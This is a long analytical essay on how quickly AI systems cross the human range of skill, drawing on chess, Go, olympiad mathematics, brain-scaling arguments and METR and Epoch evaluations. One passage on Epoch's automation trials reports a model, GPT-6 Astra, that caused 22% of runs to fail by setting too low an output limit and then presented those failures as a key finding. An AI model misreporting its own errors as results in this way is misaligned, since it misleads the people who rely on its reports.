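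Dota 2 is the best case for estimating how much work a final training run leaves out, because OpenAI's second system, trained with the final design, needed only a fifth as much computation as the first. Even the first run doesn't include the years other people spent working out the learning method. Anyone using AlphaZero's four hours to predict how fast machines will master a new skill is assuming that a suitable method already exists.

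### Faster computers or better programs

Computers became enormously faster during the long crossings, and the programs improved as well. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) tries to measure the contribution of hardware by fitting a line that relates the strength of programs in several fields to the computing power they used.

| Field | Programs | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power |
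|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 GDT points | 87% |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same amount of playing strength, so steady progress needs computing power to grow exponentially. In chess, each tenfold increase adds about 242 rating points. Climbing from a beginner's 800 to Carlsen's 2882 therefore takes 8.6 of them, or about 400 million times the computing power. Chess programs' computing power grew by 38% a year, so the climb took decades. Go programs' computing power almost doubled every year.

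The percentages in the last column measure how closely the programs follow the fitted line, not how much of the progress faster hardware caused. Later chess programs had both faster computers and better software, so a line fitted to computing power alone also picks up the effect of the software. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they credit computing power together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it. To support their causal claim, they cite engineers' experiments in which the same program does better with more computing. These experiments show that hardware helps, but not how much of the progress came from hardware rather than software.

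The protein result is much weaker than the 87% figure makes it seem. Thompson and colleagues could extract the computing power from only five of about 200 contest papers, and two of those five were on versions of AlphaFold. The figure for the first AlphaFold is an estimate, four times that of a similar program. AlphaFold 2 differed from the other systems in its whole design, and five data points are too few to separate the effect of that design from that of computing power.

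A more direct test is to run modern software on old computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) found that the slowest computer on which a modern version of Stockfish would match Kasparov was a 486 home computer, on sale in 1994. Three years later, Deep Blue needed hundreds of special chips to reach that level. With 2020 software, chess programs would therefore have crossed the top of the human range earlier, and on a home computer. Hippke estimates that better algorithms reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 100.

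Hippke later did the reverse, running an old program, Rebel 6, on a modern computer. It lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points lower should still score about 10 out of 1,000, so the gap was probably larger than 800 points, but *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* could not calculate its size from a score of zero.

Modern computers helped shape modern programs, which complicates both tests. In *Computer Chess Progress*, a forum thread, one member claimed that 20 years of software alone were worth 750 points and that all of it could have existed 20 years earlier. A chess programmer replied that Stockfish's strength comes mostly from tuning over huge numbers of very fast test games, which old computers could not have played. Some of the apparent gain from software therefore came from faster hardware.

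The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an experiment to separate these effects in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. Testers would measure how little computing power a new program needs to beat an old one running on the old computer, and how much the old program needs to beat the new one running on the new computer. The first result measures pure improvement, and the second also includes the new program's adaptation to large machines.

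In the discussion, Hippke guessed that algorithms had produced about 70% of the recent gains and computing 30%. The guess was based on 700 points from eight years of Stockfish development and 375 points from faster computers, which is closer to a 65/35 split. The 375 points also don't match Hippke's assumptions of 70 points for each doubling of speed and a 400-fold increase in speed, which would give about 600 points and an almost even split. Another participant pointed out that the 700 points come from games between versions of Stockfish, which tend to exaggerate gains.

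Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated a smaller contribution from algorithms. Across chess, Go, machine learning and three kinds of mathematical computation, gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, which would make algorithms responsible for a third to a half of all progress. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate "with low confidence".

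Estimates of algorithms' share of the progress in chess therefore range from about a third to about two thirds. The best reading is about half, and a more precise figure would not mean much because the two kinds of progress depended on each other.

Go shows this dependence even more clearly. In tests that Grace cites, each doubling of computing at first gave the older programs around 100 rating points, enough to win about 65% of games against the same program at half speed, but later doublings gave steadily fewer. A participant in Christiano's discussion noted that KataGo, which uses a neural network, can reach 5 dan on an online server with a single processor core and almost no search, a level that the older programs could not reach even on large clusters. But nobody could have trained such a network on the computers of the 1990s.

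### Practice, examples and money

The systems that crossed quickly mostly worked in verifiable domains, where a person or, often, a machine can check a proposed answer quickly and reliably. The rules of Stratego determine who won, hidden tests show whether a contest program works, and Lean checks whether a proof is valid. A system in such a domain can generate its own practice and have a computer score it, so more computing power gives it more practice.

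The best evidence that AI can improve faster by teaching itself than by learning from human games comes from Go, where DeepMind's self-taught network took less than a day to overtake an identical one trained on human games. Self-teaching was more limited in other cases. AlphaStar needed human games as well as self-play, and the small NVIDIA programming model learned far more from a stronger model's reasoning than from trial and reward.

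Fields without an automatic way to judge results can also advance if people have produced enough examples to learn from, as speech recognition and translation did. For image recognition, ImageNet supplied over a million labelled photographs. The photographs alone were not enough. Every contest team could train on them, but only AlexNet got its error rate below 25% in the first three years. Its improvement equalled about four years of progress at the previous year's rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* does not count this as a major break in the trend, which it says requires a jump of more than ten years.

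A shortage of examples can hold a field back for a long time, as in household robotics and RNA structure. A field seems to need either plentiful examples or an easy way to generate and grade its own. Driving has had plenty of data, but too little from the rare situations that matter most, and a car cannot practise crashes on the street.

The effect of money and attention is harder to judge because they tend to come with new methods. Grace's 2013 list of Go programs consists almost entirely of work by individuals, pairs and university groups. Then DeepMind entered with a company's staff and hardware. By Thompson and colleagues' rough count, the system that beat Lee Sedol used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. The same project also brought in neural networks, so the effect of its budget cannot be separated from the effect of the new method.

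In chess, spending more money on computers seems to have helped programs reach a given level sooner more than it sped up their rate of improvement. The cost of the computers used for chess peaked with the Kasparov matches and then fell, yet programs kept gaining rating points at nearly the old rate. Easy access to other people's ideas may have helped. Robert Houdart, whose program Houdini led the ratings in 2013, credited two open-source programs for much of its strength. Grace looked for a general burst of progress from open-source chess programs and did not find one.

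In the newest rows of the table, progress came more from general models than from work on any one skill. A language model trained on a large share of what people have written starts out partway up the human range in dozens of subjects, and better training then improves it in all of them at once. For example, the chess rating of Gemini, which Google sells for general use, rose by about 1,600 points between two generations. Spreading the cost over so many skills also makes it worthwhile to cross ranges that would never have justified a project of their own.

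This explains much of why the board games took decades and the expert tests took one to two years. People had to build every part of the early chess programs, while general models could already answer some of GPQA's questions when it came out. The short crossings are also not independent, since a few improvements to the same models produced most of them.

### Skills that never make the list

A list of crossings includes only skills in which machines have already crossed the human range, and this biases the durations downwards. A skill that researchers first attempted in 2020 can appear in the table only if the crossing took six years or less. Slower crossings that began that year are still under way and have no duration yet. The crossings in the table that began recently would therefore be the quick ones even if the overall pace had not changed.

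Averaging only the completed crossings would leave out the tasks that have taken longest. Ellis's table for handling objects, for example, lists a start before 1972 and "unknown" for everything after that.

The choice of what to measure also affects how fast progress appears. Grace warns that people tend to report on problems where progress is especially fast, and that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vague ones, particularly when developers use the measure to guide their work. In speech recognition, it is much easier to measure the error rate on one kind of recording than how many everyday situations a system can handle. Language model benchmarks have a similar problem, because companies see the scores and train for them. Grace's remedy is to give more weight to contests planned in advance than to examples picked afterward.

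The selection of examples can also make progress look slow. One participant in Christiano's discussion argued that chess is a poor guide to AI in general because it has such a long and steady record. Fields solved by a single breakthrough have no such record, so historians of AI keep returning to chess. The objection is fair, and it also applies to draughts and Go. Programmers also tried board games first, on computers millions of times slower than today's.

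The old board games probably overstate how long a crossing takes with current methods, while the list of recent crossings understates how long the remaining skills will take. These biases affect different estimates, so they don't cancel out.

### How far past people a machine can go

In chess and Go, machines are now far better than the best humans. Thompson and colleagues put the best chess program of 2021 at 665 points above Carlsen's record rating. If the two ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen would score about two points in 100 games against it. Thompson and colleagues also put AlphaGo Zero at 5135 and the Go champion Shin Jinseo at 3800. On the same assumption, Shin would score about one point in 2,000 games. Both gaps are only rough because they compare machine-based ratings with human ones.

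Other skills leave less room for improvement, in some games because a perfect strategy is within reach. Draughts programs reached perfect play in 2007, and Cepheus came close to it in limit hold'em. But AI Impacts points out that a draughts program could still get better at beating players who make mistakes, because a strategy that never loses does not necessarily set traps.

In other tests the answer key limits how much skill can be measured, as with the eye photographs, the ImageNet labels and the protein models scored against laboratory structures. A machine may be better than the people who wrote the key, but showing this requires separate evidence, such as whether a patient later loses sight.

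Exams have a maximum score, which AI reached on the mathematical olympiad in 2026. Forecasting accuracy also has a limit, because some events are close to random and even an ideal forecaster would get them wrong. Nobody knows how near professional forecasters are to that limit. If they are already close, the bots' failure so far to pull well ahead of them would be weak evidence about the bots' ability.

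Open-ended tasks leave the most room for improvement. An AtCoder heuristic contest rewards any better answer, and mathematics always has more theorems to prove. A machine can also become faster or cheaper to run after its answers stop improving.

The choice of scale affects how this late progress looks. Grace notes that progress that is slowing by one measure is always speeding up by some other. Doubling a chess program's speed doubles the positions it examines but adds only a fraction of a move to its search depth. Cutting an error rate from 5% to 2.5% halves the number of mistakes but adds only 2.5 points of accuracy, less than most yearly gains in the early ImageNet contests. For a system that reads medical scans, the number of mistakes is the measure that matters to patients.

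## Whether the human range is narrow or wide

Some writers think the human range is narrow compared with the abilities below and above it, so they expect AI to pass through all of it very quickly. Others think the range is wide. The dispute goes back to a chart that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, discussed in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*.

### The village idiot and Einstein

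Yudkowsky wrote that people deal only with other people, so their scale of intelligence runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His chart was a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. He put the last two close together because their brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ by "engine tweaks" at most. A reader objected that mice also have all three parts, so the list cannot show that the village idiot is closer to Einstein than to a mouse.

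Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, saw the chart at a 2006 conference and said Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky would have put a planet-sized computer there, but admitted that examples from science fiction are not evidence.

In a talk quoted by Haas (2015) in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same picture to make a forecast. He imagined AI taking many years to reach a mouse's level, many more to reach a chimpanzee's, and more again to reach the village idiot's, then surpassing the physicist Edward Witten "a few moments later".

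The chart combines the claim that abilities far above any person's are possible with the claim that AI will cross the human range quickly. Neither claim implies the other. Chess programs are now hundreds of rating points above the best human, yet they took 49 years to get from a beginner's level to the champion's.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued on physical grounds that human ability is far below what is possible. Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation in the brain gives off about a million times the minimum heat that physics requires. A mind could therefore in principle run a million times faster than a person's and do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

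*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio doubted that more computing power would bring much higher intelligence. He suggested that the growing complexity of problems might block machines and people alike, and noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. If each further step in difficulty doubles the work, a mind a million times faster gets only about 20 steps further, since 2²⁰ is about a million. There is plenty of room above people in some skills, such as chess and Go, but nobody knows how common problems that get harder this quickly are.

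The claim about time rests mainly on the similarity of human brains. If the village idiot's brain is almost the same as Einstein's, the argument goes, then engineers who can build one need little extra work to build the other. According to a reader in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the book also argues that people may not notice growth in systems that still seem stupid. A crossing of the human range would then be unexpected, but not necessarily quick.

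### Tenfold differences between people

In AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, Katja Grace argues that the human range is wide. Grace cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, which found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam mathematics contest, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. Both comparisons leave out most of the population, since only people with some skill work in laboratories or enter the Putnam.

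Grace also points to how slowly AI crossed the human range in chess, Go and draughts. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM's program Watson took only two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions to beating the best in 2011. But Grace would be surprised if the gap from beginner to champion were less than four times as large, which implies at least a decade for the whole range.

Large differences in output don't require equally large differences in ability. Suppose a scientific paper takes eight steps, from choosing a question to finishing the text, and one researcher is a third more likely than another to succeed at each. That researcher will finish about ten times as many papers, because 1.33⁸ is 9.8. In 1935 David Wechsler, who later designed the best-known intelligence tests, compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities measured in absolute units, such as running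 speed. The best were often only two or three times as good as the worst. Grace allows that the tenfold gaps may come from learning or other skills rather than general intelligence.

### Similar brains and broken parts

*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) responds to the argument from similar brains with an analogy. Someone owns a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, but some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The owner is also building a car from scratch and expects it to go very fast soon after it matches the slowest rocket car. This is a mistake because a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to repair, while designing a fast car from a slow one could take two centuries.

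People with similar brains may likewise differ because some brains have more faults. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. In a simple model, the share of faulty copies of a gene settles at about

q = u / s

where u is the chance that a working copy mutates in one generation and s is the fraction of surviving children that carriers lose. If u is 1 in 100,000 and s is 1%, about one copy in 1,000 is faulty. Neither quantity measures how hard it would be to design a better brain, so people would vary in intelligence whether improvement was easy or hard.

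Grace's argument removes the main reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that AI will cross it slowly. It also limits what we can conclude from the tenfold differences, and Grace accepts that human variation is weak evidence about the pace of AI. The conclusion would change if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain.

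### Alexander's attempt to reconcile the two views

The blogger Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's chart convincing until he read Grace's record of slow crossings. In 2017 he looked for an explanation that fitted both, in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, and considered four:

1. Harmful mutations spread people out, as Grace argued. Alexander replied that the gap between a mouse and an average person should still be far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.
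2. Brains are not built for chess. A child whose gaming computer can only run Minecraft might build a calculator out of the game's blocks, and it would be very slow however fast the computer was. Weak players may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way. But brains are well suited to driving, and self-driving cars had also stalled somewhere between the worst and best human drivers.
3. Machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their average falls within the human range. Alexander found it odd that this should happen so often.
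4. People are so far beyond other animals that even a small part of the distance is large.

Alexander thought the fourth explanation fitted the data best, though he found it shocking. He imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that reached 20 after five years and continued at the same rate would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's score, including 37.5 years to get there from the village idiot's.

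The evidence for such a scale is thin. Alexander considered the encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size and is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The gap between people and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and mice if measured by subtraction (5 against 2), but smaller if measured by division (a factor of 3 against 5). Alexander did not know which comparison to use.

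One reader attributed the slow rise of chess programs to their method, which let much faster computers look only a little further ahead, while strong human players ignore most moves without examining them. Alexander replied that this made it stranger that two such different methods often perform about equally well. Another reader answered that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance, so nobody organises one in spreadsheet work or political charm. This answer also makes Alexander's third explanation much less odd, because people rarely compare humans and machines at skills where machines are hopeless or unbeatable.

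### What doubling a brain is worth in chess

Alexander saw a less reassuring side to the fourth explanation. If evolution made people so much more intelligent than chimpanzees in a short time, then intelligence may be easy to increase by adding more of the same ingredients. Grace had already made a rough calculation of how well brains scale in Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*:

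1. Brain size and intelligence have a correlation of about 1/3, so a brain one standard deviation larger than average goes with intelligence about a third of a standard deviation above average.
2. A standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average. Doubling a brain takes about seven increases of 10%, since 1.1⁷ is 1.95.
3. Seven standard deviations of brain size therefore correspond to about two of intelligence.
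4. Human chess ratings span about 2,000 points, or roughly seven standard deviations, so each is worth about 300 points. If intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess skill, two standard deviations of intelligence are worth 2 × ½ × 300, or 300 points.

By Grace's figures, doubling a chess program's hardware adds only 30 to 60 Elo points. Rising from a beginner's rating of 800 to Carlsen's 2882 would take about seven doublings at the brain's rate but 35 to 69 at the programs' rate. An AI that scaled as brains seem to could therefore cross the human range much faster than chess programs did.

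Every step is weak. A correlation between people doesn't show what enlarging a brain would do, since better health or nutrition could raise both size and intelligence. Nobody has a brain seven standard deviations above average, and in a sample of 46 men that Alexander cites, the largest brain was only 43% bigger than the smallest. The fourth step depends on what "half" means. If intelligence accounts for half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the multiplier is 0.71 instead of 0.5 and the answer is over 400 points. Grace also mentions a published estimate of 300 points but calls it unjustified.

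The figure for programs may be too low. The line Thompson and colleagues fitted implies about 73 points per doubling, though it includes some gains from better software. Grace's estimate makes it plausible that brains scale better than old chess programs, but it isn't a sound basis for a forecast.

### Learning and knowing

Matthew Barnett tried to settle the dispute in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* by separating the ability to learn from competence, meaning what someone can already do. He argued that people differ widely in competence but much less in how fast they learn. Carlsen, for example, has practised chess for hours a day since the age of five, so his lead over a casual player mostly reflects practice. Barnett agreed with Grace about the remaining differences, comparing people to 100 identical machines, each with a different random part broken.

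An experiment from the 1960s tested learning more directly by having animals and people learn to pick the odd object out of a group. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best people 138. The best people learned more than five times as fast as the children, who learned only about twice as fast as the monkeys. Young children are a poor stand-in for adults with low ability, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that all people learn at similar rates. Barnett later accepted that learning rates are highly unequal, though less so than performance.

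A machine can outperform a person at a skill but need far more practice to learn it. Barnett estimated that AlphaGo had practiced on a hundred million games and Lee Sedol on about 50,000. AlphaGo was the stronger player, but by that count it needed 2,000 times as many games to learn.

### Yudkowsky's 2025 concession

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the chart's tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that the gap was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1. In a later exchange he said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from one level to the other. He had not changed his mind about how much room there is above Einstein.

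The change was large compared with what he had once expected. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would at some point become far smarter than anything else within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Alexander had illustrated such a jump by imagining a machine as smart as a cow on 1 January that proves the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February.

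Some participants in the discussion blamed the training method for the delay. Language models learn to imitate human writing, which quickly takes them to the level of an ordinary writer. Text that shows how the best minds think is much scarcer, so progress then slows even if the human range is narrow. Others replied that the length of the tasks models could complete had kept rising at least as fast as before. Since then, reasoning models, which learn partly by trial and reward, have passed the best people in programming contests. This is also evidence against a general slowdown.

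Another answer was that knowledge can substitute for intelligence. On this view, models perform well without being very smart because they have read so much, as suggested by their needing far more examples than people do to learn. The evidence for this from games is weaker than it looks, because self-play games are so easy to generate that developers have had little reason to make programs learn from fewer of them. One participant doubted that knowledge and intelligence can be separated. In experiments, human infants differ from chimpanzees more in how readily they copy others than in general problem-solving.

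A third group thought that a few years was still short. One participant wrote that even a ten-year gap between the village idiot and Einstein would look almost vertical on a graph of AI's history. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026 gives this view some support, though Alpöge guided the approach. If GPT-4o, released in May 2024, marks the village idiot's level, as Yudkowsky suggested, AI went from that level to the proof in about two and a half years. That is less than the 49 years chess took, but about thirty times as long as Alexander's month.

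### One line or many

AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, in a year when no robot could reliably clean an ordinary kitchen. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that such a mixture of abilities has no correct place on a chart with a single line. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much weight to give each one.

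Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 10 in housework, and a person scores 40 and 90. If the two skills count equally, the person has the higher average, 65 to 52.5. If mathematics counts three times as much as housework, the machine has the higher average, about 74 to 52.5. Both weightings are reasonable, so which one ranks higher depends on the choice of weights.

A single number describes intelligence better in people than in machines, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that such correlations hold within one species and need not hold for machines. A machine may therefore score high on an intelligence test without having the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people, or make a silly mistake despite having them.

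The objection undermines both Yudkowsky's chart and Alexander's imaginary scale, since each places mice, people and machines on one line. It doesn't affect findings that AI has crossed the human range in a single skill, because each skill has its own score. It would also matter less for a machine that beat people at everything, because the machine would rank ahead however the skills were weighted.

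### Narrow in hours, wide in decades

Even when a skill has a good scale, the human range can look narrow or wide depending on the unit. In an online debate about the chart, one participant compared a very weak chess player, assumed to be rated about 0, with a median player at 1000 and Carlsen at 2850. In rating points, the gap between the median player and Carlsen is 1.85 times the gap between the weak player and the median player. In odds, the median player is favored over the weak one by about 316 to 1 and Carlsen is favored over the median player by about 42,000 to 1, so the upper gap is 133 times as large. Rating points suit a chart better because they add, as distances along a line do, while odds multiply.

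The table gives the human range in chess, from a beginner to Carlsen's record rating, in several units. The figures for time and computing power come from the crossings described earlier.

| Unit | Size of the human range | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Score | About 2,080 Elo points | About 680 points gained above Carlsen by 2020 |
| Calendar time | 49 years | 6 years from the first program to a beginner's level |
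| Computing power | About 400 million times as much | About 600 times as much for the next 680 points |
| AlphaZero's training time | Under 4 hours | 9 hours for the whole run |

The human range is wide when measured by score, calendar time or computing power, but narrow when measured by AlphaZero's training time. Both figures for computing power are based on Thompson and colleagues' fitted line.

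Grace distinguishes performance from development effort, the work needed to build a machine that performs at a given level. The argument from similar brains depends on effort, which is hard to measure. AlphaZero's developers did not have to redesign it between its first random moves and its victory over Stockfish, so crossing the human range took almost no further design work, but they had spent years developing the method. The programmers behind Rybka and its predecessors needed new ideas or faster computers for each improvement. Crossing the human range takes little effort if a method can already go beyond it, but a great deal if each step needs more research. We can't tell which of these describes a new AI system from the similarity of human brains.

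## What crossings in narrow skills say about general capability

Forecasts of general AI progress based on single skills assume that general ability rises at the same pace as those skills. In recent years, AI systems have often needed only one to four years to go from the level of practised people to that of the best in a single skill. At that pace, AI in general would need about as long to go from an ordinary worker's ability to beyond that of the best experts in every field. A forecast based on chess, which took 49 years, would be far longer.

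### Many quick crossings can make a slow one

In 2015 Grace argued that AI would probably cross the human range in general capability gradually, as it had in board games. Backgammon programs had taken about two decades, and machine translation and driving also seemed to be moving through the range gradually. Grace reasoned that if many skills each cross the range gradually and at different times, their combination is unlikely to rise much faster.

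General ability can rise slowly even if every skill crosses the human range quickly. Suppose general ability is the average of ten skills, each scored from 0 for a beginner to 100 for the best human. Each skill rises steadily from 0 to 100 over two years, and a new one starts rising at the beginning of every year. The average gains 5 points in the first year, when only one skill is rising, then 10 a year while two are rising, and the last 5 in the eleventh year. It therefore takes 11 years to go from 0 to 100.

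Most of those 11 years come from the gaps between the starting dates. If the ten skills started a month apart, their average would go from 0 to 100 in two years and nine months. This weakens Grace's argument when it is applied to language models, because one training run improves a model in dozens of subjects at once. In 2015 Grace saw no clear reason why a general method would progress faster than narrow ones, but shared training is such a reason. Progress is still uneven across subjects. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematics tests but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

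An average is also the wrong measure for many jobs, since one bad skill can spoil the result. If a job needs all ten skills and the weakest decides the outcome, the system does no better than a beginner for nine years and then goes from beginner to best in two. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* makes a similar point about automating AI research or the whole economy, where the date and speed will probably depend on the last skills AI acquires. For most real jobs, the right measure lies somewhere between the average and the weakest skill, because a person can supply the skill that the machine lacks.

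Grace gave two reasons why the argument might fail. First, progress in chess and Go may have come mostly from faster computers, while general AI may advance through better algorithms or more training data. But better algorithms seem to account for about half of the progress in chess, and chess programs still crossed the human range slowly. Second, human thinking may gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do. This second reason depends on Grace's very rough estimate of how much doubling a brain would improve its thinking.

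### The olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether powerful AI will arrive smoothly or suddenly. Christiano expected very powerful AI to transform the economy some years before anything much stronger appeared, while Yudkowsky expected a jump with far less warning.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet that would be settled soon. Yudkowsky thought the world economy was likelier to double within four years on Christiano's view than on his own, but Christiano replied that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045. In November 2021 they found one that would be settled sooner. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest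 problem at one of those contests.

Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability Christiano did, so a gold should double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's. Without a gold, Christiano's relative credibility would have risen by a factor of about 1.1 (0.92/0.84). One reader thought doubling was far too much, since neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question.

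Christiano later said he would concede if a credible public announcement showed that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems for gold, according to a copy of the betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Google and OpenAI made such announcements that month, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won. Christiano's 4% forecast did better, because both companies' models missed the sixth problem, which Epoch AI judged much harder than anything an AI system had solved before.

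The result shows that AI improved at mathematics faster than Christiano expected. It is weak evidence of a sudden jump, because Google's systems had come within a point of gold a year earlier. Yudkowsky also thought a gold unlikely, giving it a 16% chance.

Christiano had written in advance that if he lost the bet, he would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30% to 50%, and of AI that transforms the world by 2040 from about 25% to 40%. He also warned that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. A neglected skill can improve quickly once large companies take it up, but general AI is no longer neglected. One reader who reviewed the wider debate thought that Yudkowsky had done better on the olympiad but that Christiano had been slightly better overall, since he had predicted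 heavy investment before human-level AI arrived and a smooth rise in coding ability.

### From mathematics to AI research

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues for a fast general crossing. Until mid-2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

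Patel starts with mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving one of the million-dollar Clay problems in 2026. Patel accepts Toby Ord's point that the models have shown little ability to ask deep new questions. But mathematicians prove theorems largely to understand mathematics better, whereas AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains a better model, even if no one understands why it works. Patel therefore expects persistence on well-defined problems and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields to be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

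Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its inventors published it in 2017, but the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have found it two years earlier. Researchers already knew that a technique called attention helped a network pass information across long texts and made training easier to spread over many processors. If he is right, a system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found the transformer sooner.

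One weakness in the comparison with mathematics is that results in AI research often take much longer and cost much more to check. A proof checker can test each attempt quickly and cheaply, but a training recipe that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can occupy a large cluster for weeks. A system therefore gets fewer attempts. Patel's argument also requires AI researchers to find ways of teaching skills that have no quick test, such as housework or choosing a worthwhile research question.

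Patel supports the forecast with signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that progress there on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, and METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. Faster progress on benchmarks does not show that AI can choose which experiments to run.

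### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own staff's work. Its researchers graded the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means that the organisation could hand the task over to the model. The October 2026 round covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best of the six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

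Despite the 65% score, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set too low an output limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In general, models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement.

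A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI again found that no model met its employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the benchmarks did not predict a large difference in useful work. The sample is small and comes from a single organisation, but it also suggests rapid progress: if the two rounds were comparable, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in a month. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt.

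In November, METR reported a similar gap on new tests of skills that matter for AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

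These results weaken the inference from success on checkable problems to ability at research in general, but they don't show how long the gap will last. Models seem to be improving quickly at Epoch's tasks. Before the October round, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to get AI to do his own work. It failed every task, but Hong and colleagues report that he expected this to change by the end of the decade. That is close to Patel's date of 2030, though Ho's forecast was about one researcher's job and Patel's covers every field.

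### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is an attempt to put many tasks on one scale. METR has skilled professionals attempt each task and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then has an AI agent try each task several times and fits a curve to the results. In the version that METR used to compare domains, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the model succeeds half the time. METR's typical value for β is 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need tasks of about 24 minutes.

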